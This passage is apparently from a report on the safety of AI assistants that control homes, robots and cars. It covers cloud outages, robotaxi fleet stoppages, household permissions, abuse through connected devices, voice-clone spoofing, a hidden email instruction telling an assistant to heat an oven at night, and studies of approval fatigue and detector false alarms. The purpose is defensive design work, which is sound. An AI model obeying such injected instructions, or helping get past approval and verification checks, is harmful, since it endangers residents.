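An attack through an update channel could do more lasting damage, because it would replace the software that enforces a machine's limits. NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, describes a weakness in how Unitree packages its updates that appeared to affect every product it sold in February 2026. At that time, there was no publicly documented way to install a false update on a robot without its owner's knowledge. The usual defence is for machines to install only updates digitally signed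 by the manufacturer, which keeps the signing key away from its ordinary servers. Releasing an update to a small share of customers first also limits the harm from an honest mistake.

### The Amazon failure of October 2025

On the night of 19 October 2025, a fault at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to other companies, disrupted banks, airlines and household devices. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to the internet address record of a database that many other services use. Three copies of a program ran independently in separate locations to keep that record up to date, so that updates would continue if one copy failed.

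But all three copies wrote to the same record. One had fallen far behind and was still applying an old list of addresses. It had checked at the start that its list was newer than the one in use, but this was no longer true by the time it wrote to the record. A second copy had meanwhile installed a newer list and begun deleting outdated ones. The slow copy overwrote the new list with its old one, and the second copy then deleted the old one, which left the record empty. None of the copies could repair the record, so engineers had to fix it by hand. A hub makes the same kind of mistake when it acts on an old reading of a door's state.

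The engineers restored the addresses in just over two and a half hours, but the disruption lasted about fourteen and a half. The system that manages Amazon's physical servers had lost its connections to many of them and tried to renew them all at once. This took so long that connections timed out before it finished, which created more work. Amazon had no established procedure for this, and its engineers had to limit incoming work and restart parts of the system. A smart-home service could get stuck in a similar way if every hub in a city reconnected as soon as the power came back. Having each hub wait a random time before reconnecting makes this less likely.

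### Why backups fail together

The value of a backup depends on how many of its failures it shares with the thing it backs up. Suppose a household has two ways of sending a stop command to its robot, and each fails with a probability of 0.001, or once in a thousand attempts. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail together is

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001, or one in a million

Now suppose that a tenth of each one's failures come from a shared cause, such as an outage at the cloud service that both use. The shared cause then has a probability of 0.0001, and each route also has a 0.0009 chance of failing by itself. The chance of losing both is

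0.0001 + 0.0009 × 0.0009 ≈ 0.0001, or about one in 10,000

The household loses both routes about 100 times as often as the first calculation suggests, nearly always because of the shared cause. A third route through the same cloud service would hardly change the result. Reducing the shared portion from a tenth of failures to a hundredth would lower the risk to about one in 91,000, so a different kind of backup helps more than another of the same kind. Having both home broadband and a mobile connection protects against a cut cable, but neither helps if the cloud service is down. A button on the robot shares far fewer causes of failure with either connection.

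The shared portion is hard to estimate. A family may buy a lock and a camera from different brands as a precaution, but they can't tell from the boxes that both rely on the same Amazon data centres.

### Losing the assistant and losing the controls

When Amazon's cloud service failed, some households lost their assistant and others lost control of their machines. Owners of Ring doorbell cameras and Alexa speakers reported that their devices had stopped working, according to OPB's *Amazon cloud computing outage disrupts Snapchat, Ring and many other online services* (2025). A resident whose Alexa speaker fails can still use the wall switch. Recovery could be slow. In *Alexa AWS October 20 Outage* (2025), Sonos told owners of its speakers that they might have to reconnect Alexa themselves, and it did not close the incident until 5 December.

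In a 2025 forum thread titled *Is SmartThings having issues?*, some users of Samsung's SmartThings reported that some of their saved routines, which ran on a hub in the house, kept working, but they couldn't control the same devices from the app. Many devices also showed the wrong status. For other users, no routines worked. A routine that keeps running is useful for turning on a porch light at dusk, but it could be dangerous if it turns on a heater that the owner can't check or stop remotely.

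The AWS outage caused more trouble for owners of Eight Sleep beds, which heat and cool the mattress with water. 404 Media's *The AWS Outage Bricked People’s $2,700 Smartbeds* reports that some were stuck with the heat turned up or the bed in a sitting position, and one woman had to unplug hers. The bed has its own temperature buttons, but they worked only with an internet connection, according to *AWS outage reminds us why $2,449 Internet-dependent beds are a bad idea*. One owner woke up too hot and kept tapping the controls without effect. SlashGear's *The Amazon Web Services Outage Even Broke People's Beds* reports that the manufacturer later added a mode that uses Bluetooth during outages.

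The bed's heater, pump and buttons were in the same room and working. The buttons depended on a distant server only because the manufacturer designed them that way. Anyone can test a household device for this fault by disconnecting the router and trying the device's own controls. The result matters most for devices that heat, lock or move.

### Robotaxis that stopped together

When many machines share a dependency, one failure can stop them all at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and affected 130,000 customers at its peak. Waymo's robotaxis stopped mid-ride with their hazard lights flashing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025).

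The cars had their own power and could drive without traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, treating each as a four-way stop. But a car sometimes sent a request to a control centre for a person to confirm that its choice was safe. The cars all depended on the same staff for this, and the power cut caused so many requests at once that the replies came late.

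An example with invented numbers shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose 20 helpers each answer one request a minute, and 1,000 cars each normally ask for help once an hour. That makes about 17 requests a minute, which the helpers can manage. If a power cut makes every car ask three times an hour, 50 requests arrive each minute and the backlog grows by 30 a minute. After ten minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and the next car will wait about 15 minutes, possibly in the middle of a junction.

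Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, adds in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a poor system for sorting requests can cause longer delays than a shortage of helpers alone would. Some of the stopped cars were blocking others, so the helpers might have had to free particular cars first. He argues that a car waiting for help should keep moving safely or reach a low-risk place, and that neither should include pausing in an active lane in a way no human driver would.

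Waymo paused the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. It then began giving the cars more information about power cuts so that they would cross dark junctions more decisively. This should shorten the queue, but it also removes some human checks in the conditions where the software has the least experience. Whether this is a good trade depends on how often the helpers used to correct the cars, which Waymo did not disclose.

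A more serious stoppage followed in the Chinese city of Wuhan on 31 March 2026. Cars from Baidu's Apollo Go service began stopping on main roads at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global (2026), which puts the Wuhan fleet at more than 1,000. A traffic officer counted at least 100 affected cars. The doors could be opened, but some passengers were afraid to get out into heavy traffic, GDN Online reports. Some passengers were trapped for up to two hours, Gioino (2026) found, and several drivers ran into the back of stopped cars. Police said nobody was hurt.

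凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) attributes the stoppage to a lost connection between the cars and Baidu's cloud service, which triggered a "minimal risk" response that made the cars stop where they were. A customer service agent also told one passenger that the network had failed. But Baidu had not published the cause by early September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026), so the explanation remains unconfirmed.

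If that account is right, each car followed a rule that looks sensible for a single car. Traffic can go around one robotaxi that stops in its lane, but a hundred stopping together can close a ring road to ambulances. Engineers who design a safe state for a fleet therefore have to consider what happens if every machine enters it at the same time.

China suspended new robotaxi permits a few weeks later and had lifted the suspension by late July, according to *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026). Apollo Go returned in August to some of Wuhan's outer districts, where the roads are simpler. A mandatory national standard, whose final draft was ready in June, would require a car's onboard system to handle a poor connection or the loss of remote help. That would address the suspected cause in Wuhan and would also have helped in San Francisco.

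On November 18, 2026, a storm flooded streets in San Francisco, and several Waymo cars got stuck and caused traffic jams (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). Waymo had already reduced its fleet because of the forecast, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026), and it paused the service at about 11 a.m. The smaller fleet probably limited the jams.

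The same week, Waymo stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide after repeated incidents in construction zones led California's regulators to intervene (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Cars that share a driving system may share its weaknesses, so a problem in one state can be a reason to stop them in all the others, whereas other drivers can keep going when one human driver handles roadworks badly.

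### Why "switch everything off" can cause harm

Switching everything off can be dangerous when a resident finds a stranger controlling the house. It is a good response for a lamp or an oven, but a sudden loss of power makes several other machines hazardous.

| Machine | What a sudden shutdown can do | Better safe state | What the machine needs for this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving car | Leave it in a live lane, perhaps without lights | Slow down, leave the traffic lane and park with hazard lights on | Its own sensors and driving software, with reserve power for steering and brakes |
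| Door lock | Trap people in a fire if it stays shut, or admit a burglar if it opens | Locked from outside, but always easy to open from inside | A mechanical handle inside and a key outside |
| Heater | Let pipes freeze or a frail resident get dangerously cold | Portable heater off; central heating at a low, steady temperature | A local thermostat and a separate cut-out for overheating |
| Robot carrying a load | Drop a pan of hot water, or let an arm fall on someone | Stop, keep hold of the load and lower it if the space below is clear | A grip and joint brakes that hold without power |
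| Humanoid that falls without power | Topple onto a child or down the stairs | Sit or kneel in a clear space, then cut power to the motors | A reserve of battery power and a balance controller that works without the assistant |

The right choice can also change from minute to minute. A humanoid robot that has trapped somebody's hand should release its grip immediately, even if it drops what it is carrying. A car filling with smoke should stop sooner than one that has only lost its data connection. The local controller has to tell these cases apart because the assistant may have failed.

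The order in which the resident shuts things off also matters. If the resident unplugs the hub first, a heater that an intruder has turned up may stay on, as the beds did when Amazon's service failed. Turning off the router may stop an intruder who is connecting from outside the house, but it also stops the cameras from sending pictures and a connected smoke alarm from alerting a resident who is away. Cutting the power at the main switch stops the freezer and may stop a breathing machine.

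In a break-in, the resident mainly needs to end the intruder's access. A better emergency command would cancel every token, block new commands from outside and let each machine put itself in a safe state. The household should be able to give this command by hand at the hub, since the intruder may have changed the password. It would work well for the heating and the lock, but a car that depends on remote help might still need a separate, protected connection until it has parked.

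An emergency command that reaches every machine also creates a new shared dependency. Anyone who stole access to it could stop a family's car on a motorway, or a whole fleet of cars if the manufacturer could also send it. The command should therefore tell a moving car to park as soon as it is safe, and the car's local controller should reject any remote order to cut the power at speed.

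## Whose orders the assistant should follow

A harmful order can come from someone who lives in the house and has logged in with their own password, and stronger defences against outsiders don't prevent this. The assistant's designers have to decide how it identifies the speaker, what that person may command, and whose interests it considers even if they give no orders. Many products base all three decisions on the account, so the account holder can command nearly everything and the assistant barely considers the interests of people without an account.

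| Person | How the assistant might recognise them | What they should be able to command | What counts whoever gives the orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Account, phone or voice | Nearly every device, and the settings | Safety, property and privacy |
| Partner | Own account, or only a voice | The same as the owner in a shared home | Coming and going without surveillance |
| Child | Child account or voice | Lights and music, but not the oven | Safety, and more privacy with age |
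| Guest | Often not at all | Lights and heating in their room | A way out, and no secret recording |
| Driver | Key, phone or driver profile | The route, the cabin and the driving | Control of the car while driving it |
| Passenger | Perhaps only by seat | Their own window, and a request to stop | Getting out at a safe place |
| Passer-by near a robot | Not at all | "Stop" | Not getting hurt |

The passer-by has no authority over the robot's work but has a strong interest in not being hit by it. The robot should therefore stop for anyone nearby who tells it to, without checking who they are, although this rule would not suit a car on a motorway. Pranksters will sometimes abuse the rule, but a delayed delivery matters much less than an injury.

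### Recognising the speaker

Voice is a convenient way to identify who is speaking because every spoken request contains it. According to Google, its Voice Match feature distinguishes household members mainly so that the assistant can personalise its responses to each of them. Android Authority reports that Google also used to let people unlock their phones by voice, with a warning that a similar voice or a recording might work, but later removed the feature.

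Voice cloning has made the problem worse. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, trained three free cloning programs on 20 minutes of speech from each of 50 Mandarin speakers. Anyone who lives with a speaker can easily record that much. The researchers then tested the clones on a speaker-verification model, set so strictly that it accepted the wrong person's natural voice only once in 10,000 attempts. The model accepted 43% of the clones from the least successful program and 83% from the most successful. The researchers trained the model themselves, so the rates for commercial products could be higher or lower.

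Software that detects fake voices works well mainly on the cloning programs it has learned from. Hong and colleagues' detector had an error rate of 0.83% on those and 24.84% on eight newer systems. These are equal error rates, so at the second setting the detector would pass about a quarter of the fakes and reject about a quarter of the genuine recordings. If it performed that badly in a home where the family gives 20 spoken commands a day, it would reject this many real ones:

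20 × 0.25 = 5 a day

Most families would turn it off.

People can't reliably detect voice clones either. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, the typical participant judged a clone and a real recording to be the same person 83% of the time, compared with 11% for two different people with similar voices. Tang (2026) found clones less convincing in *VIPBench*, where listeners judged the clone and the real speaker to be different people in 41% of responses, but the clones still passed more often than not.

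Face recognition has weaknesses too. When a Nest camera cannot see a face, it also uses signals such as body size and the colour of clothing, according to Google's *Learn about familiar face detection*. Those signals are good enough for an alert that a daughter is home, but not for unlocking the door, because a burglar could be wearing a similar coat. Detecting a phone shows only that the phone is nearby, and a login shows only that someone knew the password or had an unlocked device. Requiring both an unlocked phone and a familiar voice is safer than relying on either alone, though partners often know each other's PINs.

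How certain the assistant must be about who is speaking depends on the command. It can turn on the hall light for anyone, but it must know who is asking before it reads out a diary.

### Miloco 2.0 and its memory of the family

Xiaomi's household assistant, Miloco 2.0, identifies family members by face, body shape and other features, and early each morning it turns the patterns it has observed into a long-term record of the home, as 郑敏芳 (2026) reports in *当大模型走入物理世界*. In Xiaomi's demonstrations, it gives the husband bright, warm light when he sits at the computer in the study and gives his wife softer light when she writes notes. It also reminds her to sit properly because her file mentions back trouble, according to 智东西.

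People it doesn't recognise go into a "stranger pool" until the user confirms who they are. This is a sensible precaution against mistaking a visitor for a relative, but because the user does the confirming, a babysitter could be named in the household's records without agreeing to it. Google warns owners of its cameras that the law in some places may require a visitor's consent for face recognition.

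These examples show recognition being used to adapt the home to each person, but not to limit what each person may command. The whole installation needs only one Xiaomi account linked to the household's devices. Xiaomi promises to delete raw recordings within 30 days, but the record of habits is meant to last, and it may reveal more than the recordings. In one demonstration, the system detects that someone has come home later than usual and greets them with sympathy for working late. A jealous partner could use the same information to demand an explanation.

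### Roles in Google Home and Matter

Google Home has two main roles, Admin and Member. An Admin can add and remove devices and people, see all recordings and delete the home. A Member gets basic controls, including live camera views. An Admin can also grant a Member "Settings" access, which gives full control of the devices, and "Activity" access, which shows the history of cameras, locks and people's presence. Accounts for children under 13 start as Members with both kinds of access switched off.

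Two partners can both be Admins, but either can then remove the other, so whoever acts first keeps control. When someone leaves, those who stay lose access to any thermostats, locks and cameras that person set up. Settings access covers every device in the home, including later additions, so it can't give a babysitter full control of the heating without also giving control of the locks. By contrast, a manager can restrict outside apps to selected types of device, according to Google's *Data security and privacy on linked third-party app*.

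Matter works at a lower level. Controllers such as hubs and phone apms form a secure network with the devices, called a fabric, and each device keeps a list of what each controller may do. Matter's *Access Control Guide* sets out four levels of permission. View normally lets a controller read a device's state, and Operate normally lets it send commands. Manage allows more restricted operations, and Administer includes permission to change the list itself. Nordic Semiconductor's *Matter multiple fabrics feature* explains that the controller that sets up a device automatically becomes its administrator, and that one device can have several unconnected administrators.

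These rights belong to controllers, not people. If a mother, a babysitter and a saved rule all send commands through the same hub, the lock receives them all from one source, so only the hub can treat them differently. The list of rights can also be short, because a manufacturer has to support only three entries per fabric with four controllers in each, or 12 controllers in total. An entry has no field for the time of day or for who is at home.

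An owner-and-guest scheme leaves out many ordinary arrangements. A divorced father may need to open the door when he brings the children back, but he has no business watching the cameras. A cleaner might need to get in on Tuesday mornings only. Two partners may want a rule that neither can remove the other without a week's notice. Researchers have recommended more detailed permissions that depend on both the device and the person, according to *Security and Privacy Perspectives of People Living in Shared Home Environments* (2024). The drawback is the work involved. The seven kinds of people in the table and eight devices would need

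7 × 8 = 56 permissions

Few families will fill in such a form, so the manufacturer's defaults will decide most cases. A language model could ask about the exceptions in ordinary language, as long as the hub stores and enforces the answers.

Some people in the house have no role at all. According to *Regulation, Power, and the Compliance Paradox* (2026), employers and heads of household in Jordan decide which devices enter the home and how people use them, while domestic workers, especially migrant women, have little legal protection and depend on the job. *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron*, a 2026 study of domestic workers in the UK, takes its title from a comparison with Tolkien's all-seeing villain. Giving a nanny a guest account would let her turn on the lights, but it would not stop her employer from watching her all day. Protecting her privacy requires limiting what the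 employer can do, for example by banning cameras in the room where she sleeps.

### When the account holder locks the door

Suppose Mark holds the household's account and is at work. He tells the assistant, "Keep the front door locked until I get home." His partner, Ana, is in the house and says, "Open the door, I'm going out."

The assistant can recognise both of them correctly and still do the wrong thing. Mark is an Admin and Ana is a Member, so a system that follows the higher rank would keep her locked in. But Mark's authority over the lock doesn't extend to Ana. She is an adult who wants to leave, and she could die in a fire if she were locked in, so the assistant should open the door. It can still apply Mark's order to people outside. If he gave the order because of a burglar in the street, the assistant can pass on the warning and let Ana decide.

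A mechanical handle on the inside is better still, because it takes the decision away from the assistant.

The assistant should not give the same answer to a small child, such as a four-year-old who wants to go out alone. An adult in the house can supervise the child and still open the door in an emergency. For someone with dementia who may wander into traffic, an alert to a carer when the door opens is less restrictive than a lock. The law and the people responsible for the person's care should determine whether anyone may lock them in. Holding the smart-home account should not be enough to give someone that authority.

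In a parked car, the inside handle should likewise work whatever the account holder has ordered. If a passenger asks to get out while the car is driving itself at 100 kilometres per hour, the car should keep the door locked until it has stopped at the nearest safe place, then let the passenger out. It should do this even if the account holder has told it to continue to the destination, because ignoring the request would trap the passenger. When a person is driving, an owner elsewhere should not be able to change how the car drives or distract the driver with the horn or the climate control.

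### Abuse through connected homes and cars

Courts have already heard claims that people used a car's app to harass a partner. A Sydney man was guilty of 30 domestic violence offences after he used the app for his former partner's Tesla to harass her and change the car's settings, according to Tech Times UK's *Woman's Abusive Ex Remotely Controlled Her Tesla's Speed, Temperature and Locks* (2026). A San Francisco woman alleged in a lawsuit that her husband harassed her through a Tesla they owned together, according to press reports in the Oregon Legislature's records.

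A New York Times report republished by RSN describes a man who would start his wife's Lexus in the garage in the middle of the night. Exhaust building up in a garage could kill the victim even if the abuser only wanted to frighten her.

Alshehri and Ben Salem (2020), in *Are Smart Home Devices Abandoning IPV Victims?*, reviewed earlier findings and concluded that smart homes make domestic abuse more effective and less risky for the abuser. An abuser can act from a distance, and a victim may not be sure whether a person or a fault turned off the heating. A team at the University of New South Wales studied abuse through connected cars and urged carmakers to act, according to Australasian Lawyer's *Connected cars pose domestic and family violence risks, UNSW report warns* (2026).

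Court cases and survivors' accounts show that this abuse happens, but not how common it is. Partner violence as a whole affects about one in four women who have ever had a partner, according to World Health Organization figures in *Same violence, different answer* (2026). Most of it may not involve a smart home or a connected car, but a company that sells an assistant to a million couples has to expect some of its customers to be abusers.

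One assistant makes such abuse easier by putting location, cameras and physical control behind one account. An abuser can ask, "When did she get home last night, and was anyone with her?" instead of checking the car's app, the camera recordings and the lock's history separately. He can also tell the assistant to alert him whenever she goes out. If it keeps a household memory, that memory also records her usual routine, which makes any change easy to spot.

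The victim may also ask the assistant for help and get poor advice. *Same violence, different answer* cites an expert review of four language models, two of them built for people facing partner violence. The reviewers rated most of the answers about abuse through technology as inaccurate, incomplete or unsafe, and 60% lacked critical safety warnings. In a shared home, even a good answer is dangerous if the abuser can read the conversation.

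### Why removing access can be slow or dangerous

A victim who wants to cut off an abuser first has to find every way in. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, lists phones, watches, car apps, vacuum cleaners, doorbells, modems and home hubs, and warns that it is easy to miss one. Suppose someone has a 95% chance of dealing with each of these seven correctly. The chance of dealing with all of them is

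0.95^7 ≈ 0.70, or 70%

so about three in ten people would leave the abuser some access. Matter adds another place to look, since removing a person from one app doesn't remove a second administrator who connected the lock through a different app.

Cars can be even harder, because the manufacturer controls the account and may deal only with the registered owner. CalMatters spoke to survivors who could not get the manufacturer to turn off location tracking, even though they had a restraining order and a judge had given them the family car. RSN reports that a Louisiana detective contacted Mercedes more than a dozen times about a stalking case without success. In Tech Times UK's *Woman Says Ex Used BMW's App to Stalk Her* (2026), a woman whose former husband tracked her through BMW's app said that a dealership told her to buy a new car.

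Removing an abuser's access quickly can be dangerous, because some abusers become more violent when they lose control. Google Home notifies people when someone removes them, so a victim who still lives with the abuser could face him minutes later. The notification is useful when an abuser removes the victim. Removing someone can also delete video history, which the victim may need as evidence. Before she changes any settings, she may want to save the recordings and have somewhere safe to go, ideally with help from a domestic violence adviser.

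### Remedies and their costs

Local override means that a person in the room can operate a machine by hand even if the account holder has ordered something else. Matter 1.6 includes a limited version for thermostats. According to TechYes, the thermostat ignores an automated request that arrives moments after someone changes the temperature by hand. An abuser could wait and send another command, so a victim would need an override that lasts for hours. Local override also lets a child or a careless guest change the heating schedule, but this kind of drawback is worth accepting for door handles and for thermostats with safe limits.

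Visible logs would show who sent each command and who looked at the car's location. eSafety has called for such logs so that victims can take them to the police, according to 1 Earth Media's *When Your Car Knows Too Much*. A log would also help a person who suspects that someone is turning off the heating on purpose. But a full log of the front door records when everyone comes and goes. In Google Home, an Admin can see this history, but a Member without Activity access cannot. A better log would show people the commands that affected them and who had viewed their data, without giving the account holder a record of everyone's movements.

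Separate profiles would let each adult keep their conversations, location and habits private from the other, even if the other pays for the service. The family would have to spend more time on setup, and the assistant would need to recognise speakers more reliably than it can by voice alone. Profiles give little protection against a partner who demands the password. eSafety stresses that sharing under pressure is not consent, but software can't easily detect that pressure.

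A quick way to split shared access would help most when a couple separates. Matter 1.6 has an optional feature called Joint Fabric, which merges two systems so that both administrators can manage all the devices. An administrator can later separate the systems in a single action, according to CableLabs' *What Is Joint Fabric?* (2026), which gives the example of a landlord who keeps the equipment when a tenant leaves. For a couple, the software would also have to determine who keeps control of the lock, which should normally be whoever still lives there. Both systems must support the feature, and Matter doesn't cover cars.

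Carmakers have resisted some of the pressure to change. In June 2026 they warned that a California law meant to protect stalking victims could freeze sales of new cars from 1 July. Carscoops' *Automakers Warn California's Stalking-Victim Law Could Freeze New Car Sales July 1* (2026) advised readers not to expect this. eSafety wants emergency lockouts and a requirement that dealerships reset accounts when a car changes owners. Its head, Julie Inman Grant, called these "solvable design issues".

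A lockout that works quickly will sometimes help the wrong person. An abuser could use it to shut out the victim, and a thief could use it to stop the owner from tracking a stolen car. Requiring a court order first would prevent most of this but could leave a victim exposed for weeks. A reasonable compromise is to let anyone with the car's key block all remote access from inside the car for a few days, and to require documents for a longer block. An owner who is wrongly locked out couldn't use the app for those days but could still drive with a key.

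## Limits, confirmations and independent safety controls

A household with a car, a cleaning robot, a front door lock, an oven and a heating system can use layers of protection so that one mistake does not by itself cause a fire or leave a door open. Suppose an email contains a hidden instruction for the assistant to heat the oven to 250 degrees at night. The assistant should have no access to the oven while it reads email. If it does have access, the hub should ask a resident to approve the command. If a sleepy resident approves it by mistake, the oven's own timer should end the heating, and anyone who smells smoke can turn the oven off at the knob. These layers help only if they fail for different reasons. If the hub manages the permissions, requests the approval and runs the timer, an attacker who breaks into the hub can disable all three protections.

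### Permissions for seven actions

The right limits depend on what a mistake could do and how soon somebody would notice it. The table gives one reasonable set for this household. The times are starting points that a manufacturer would have to adjust through testing.

| Action | Default | Proof of identity | Confirmation | Time limit | Check in the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a device's state | Allow, except for cameras, door history and the car's location | None for a temperature; a personal login for the exceptions | None | The current request | The device adds the time of the reading |
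| Dimming lights | Allow | None | None | None | Lights on the stairs keep a minimum brightness |
| Heating an oven | Ask | An adult's voice or phone | Yes, naming the oven and the temperature | One use, two hours at most | Maximum temperature, timer and overheating cut-out |
| Unlocking a door | Refuse without a code or a phone | A code or an unlocked phone, never a voice alone | Yes, naming the door | One unlocking within 30 seconds | The bolt returns once the door has closed, and the inside handle always works |
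| Moving a robot near a person | Allow at low speed | An adult to start a task; nobody needs proof to stop it | Only for hot, sharp or heavy loads | One task | A speed limit that falls with distance, contact sensors and a stop button |
| Starting a car remotely | Refuse if it has an engine and may be indoors | The driver's key or phone | Yes, stating where the car is | Ten minutes of running | Gear in Park, a recent reading that the car is outdoors, and an engine timer |
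| Changing a car's driving | Refuse from outside the car | Presence in the driver's seat | None, but the driver can cancel | A few seconds, after which the order lapses | The driving system checks the traffic and can refuse |

The last row has no confirmation step because a question about a turning would distract the driver and probably arrive after the car had passed it. Dimming the lights also needs no confirmation, since unnecessary questions make people more likely to ignore important ones. The final column matters most because its checks still work if an intruder controls the assistant, the account and the hub.

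Google's *Secondary User Verification* sets similar rules for companies whose devices work with its assistant. They must require a PIN for unlocking a door, opening a door, garage, gate or window, disarming an alarm, and switching a camera on or off. Google advises against a simple yes or no for security devices. The device maker's service checks the PIN, so a language model can't approve the command by itself. The rules address burglary more than fire. They don't require a PIN or a yes for an oven, although they do require a yes for air conditioners in Japan. Anyone in the room can hear a spoken PIN, so entering it on a keypad or phone is better.

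Google requires outside apps to pass a certification, which covers how they handle data, before they can request access to locks.

### Permissions that expire

Least privilege should limit how long an assistant can use a device as well as which devices it can use. A resident who asks the assistant to run the oven at six in the evening has no reason to let it control the oven at midnight.

In *HearthNet*, Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026) built a home system in which several language-model agents propose commands but none has lasting authority over a device. For each command, a coordinating agent issues a lease, a short-lived permission for one agent to perform one operation within a set range of values. When someone told the system "I'm working from home today", the agents set the lights below 60% brightness and the speaker below 30% volume. The lease also records the state of the home at approval.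 If that state has since changed, the software that controls the device rejects the command, which protects the household from plans based on old readings.

The prototype rejected all five outdated commands and all five expired or invalid leases in its tests, and it rejected nothing valid. Requests took a median of eight seconds, mostly because of the language models. Checking a lease nearly always took less than a hundredth of a millisecond, so it added practically nothing to the wait. The tests were small, with only five trials of each kind and a home with about ten devices. The researchers also assumed that agents might crash but would not act maliciously. If a hidden instruction misled the coordinating agent, the agent could issue a valid lease for the wrong command.

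Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez took a blunter approach in their smart-home tests. They wrote the agent's tools by hand, let the user revoke its access instantly and left critical devices out of the home. Many families could also exclude critical devices by not connecting the lock or the oven.

A permission that expires during an action can itself cause problems, such as leaving a garage door half open. The time limit should therefore apply only to starting an action, and the local controller should finish or reverse any action already under way. Commands to stop should not require a time-limited permission.

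### How confirmation fails

People who approve many requests stop examining them. The largest test comes from software development, where Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, used to ask before running most commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these prompts. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the researchers replaced one ordinary prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

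Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most of the prompts with an automatic check, and the testers were not working on their own projects. A resident would probably be more careful about their own front door. But the decline during a session is hard to explain except by habit or tiredness, which also occur at home.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in real work. The study followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI. They approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of code written by humans fell over the same months, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. The AI's code may have improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals.

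A household could try to avoid repeated questions by setting rules in advance. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people without a professional software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user requested. Some participants approved each action separately. Others first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

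The people with rules saw fewer prompts, an average of 10.9 instead of 18, but the share of overreach they blocked was 20 percentage points lower. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went through, a person had approved 133. Manufacturers should set firm defaults for dangerous actions, because most families will probably choose "ask" if it is offered.

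Asking users to approve a whole plan instead of each action may also help. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans presented for approval, compared with 3% of single commands. Some probably objected to the approach rather than to a danger, but they were reading the plans. When a resident leaves for work, the assistant could show the whole plan once instead of asking about the heating, the robot and the lock separately.

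A vague confirmation prompt can mislead even an attentive person. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with AI agents and users' files, and links 31 of them to prompts that showed a command without its effect. In a home, "Switch to Home mode?" sounds harmless, but if a saved rule unlocks the front door in that mode, a clearer prompt would be "This will unlock the front door, and nobody is home."

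Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such details in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests from an office agent, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. In one case, the user had allowed the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent asked to send a file that had an ordinary name but contained the full invoices.

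| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

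Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The gain from stating the consequence was small enough to be due to chance, though stating it also saved time. Even the best prompt let through about a quarter of the unsafe requests, so a confirmation step cannot be the only safeguard for a lock or an oven.

Approval can also fail when someone else controls the device that asks for it. An intruder who has taken over a resident's phone can make it display "Dim the lights?" when the request is to unlock the front door, or can press "yes" themselves. Hossain and colleagues recommend tying each approval to the exact action and checking again if any detail changes. This stops software from swapping the command after approval but doesn't help if the phone shows a false description. For a lock, the resident should therefore confirm by entering a code on a keypad attached to the door.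 The lock's local controller should check the code, so that no message from the phone can replace it.

### Why a good detector raises mostly false alarms

In Anthropic's experiment, the automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw, and its performance did not decline during a session. The announcement doesn't give a false alarm rate, which would matter a great deal in a home because hostile requests are rare there.

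Suppose one request in 10,000 is hostile, and a detector catches 99% of hostile requests but wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. In a million requests, there are 100 hostile ones and 999,900 honest ones:

true alarms = 100 × 0.99 = 99

false alarms = 999,900 × 0.01 ≈ 9,999

The detector raises about 100 false alarms for each true one. A family that makes 50 requests a day would get a false alarm every two days and a true one roughly every 200 days. By the time a true alarm came, most people would dismiss it out of habit.

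A higher catch rate hardly changes this, because catching every hostile request would add only one true alarm per million requests. Lowering the false-alarm rate helps far more, but it would have to fall from 1% to 0.01% to give one false alarm for each true one.

Using the detector only on dangerous commands can have the same effect. Suppose one request in 100 involves the lock, the oven or the car, and all the hostile requests are among them. The detector then examines 10,000 requests out of the million, and 9,900 of these are honest:

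false alarms = 9,900 × 0.01 = 99

There are still 99 true alarms, so half of all alarms are now real. The permission table makes this possible by separating dangerous commands from harmless ones before any detector runs.

### The Simplex design

Some protections work even if no one recognises that a request is hostile or mistaken. In the Simplex design, a simple, verified controller takes over when a complex one approaches the limits of safe operation. *GURU* (2026) credits the design to a 2001 paper by Sha. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first used it to try out new controllers on equipment where a failure would be dangerous.

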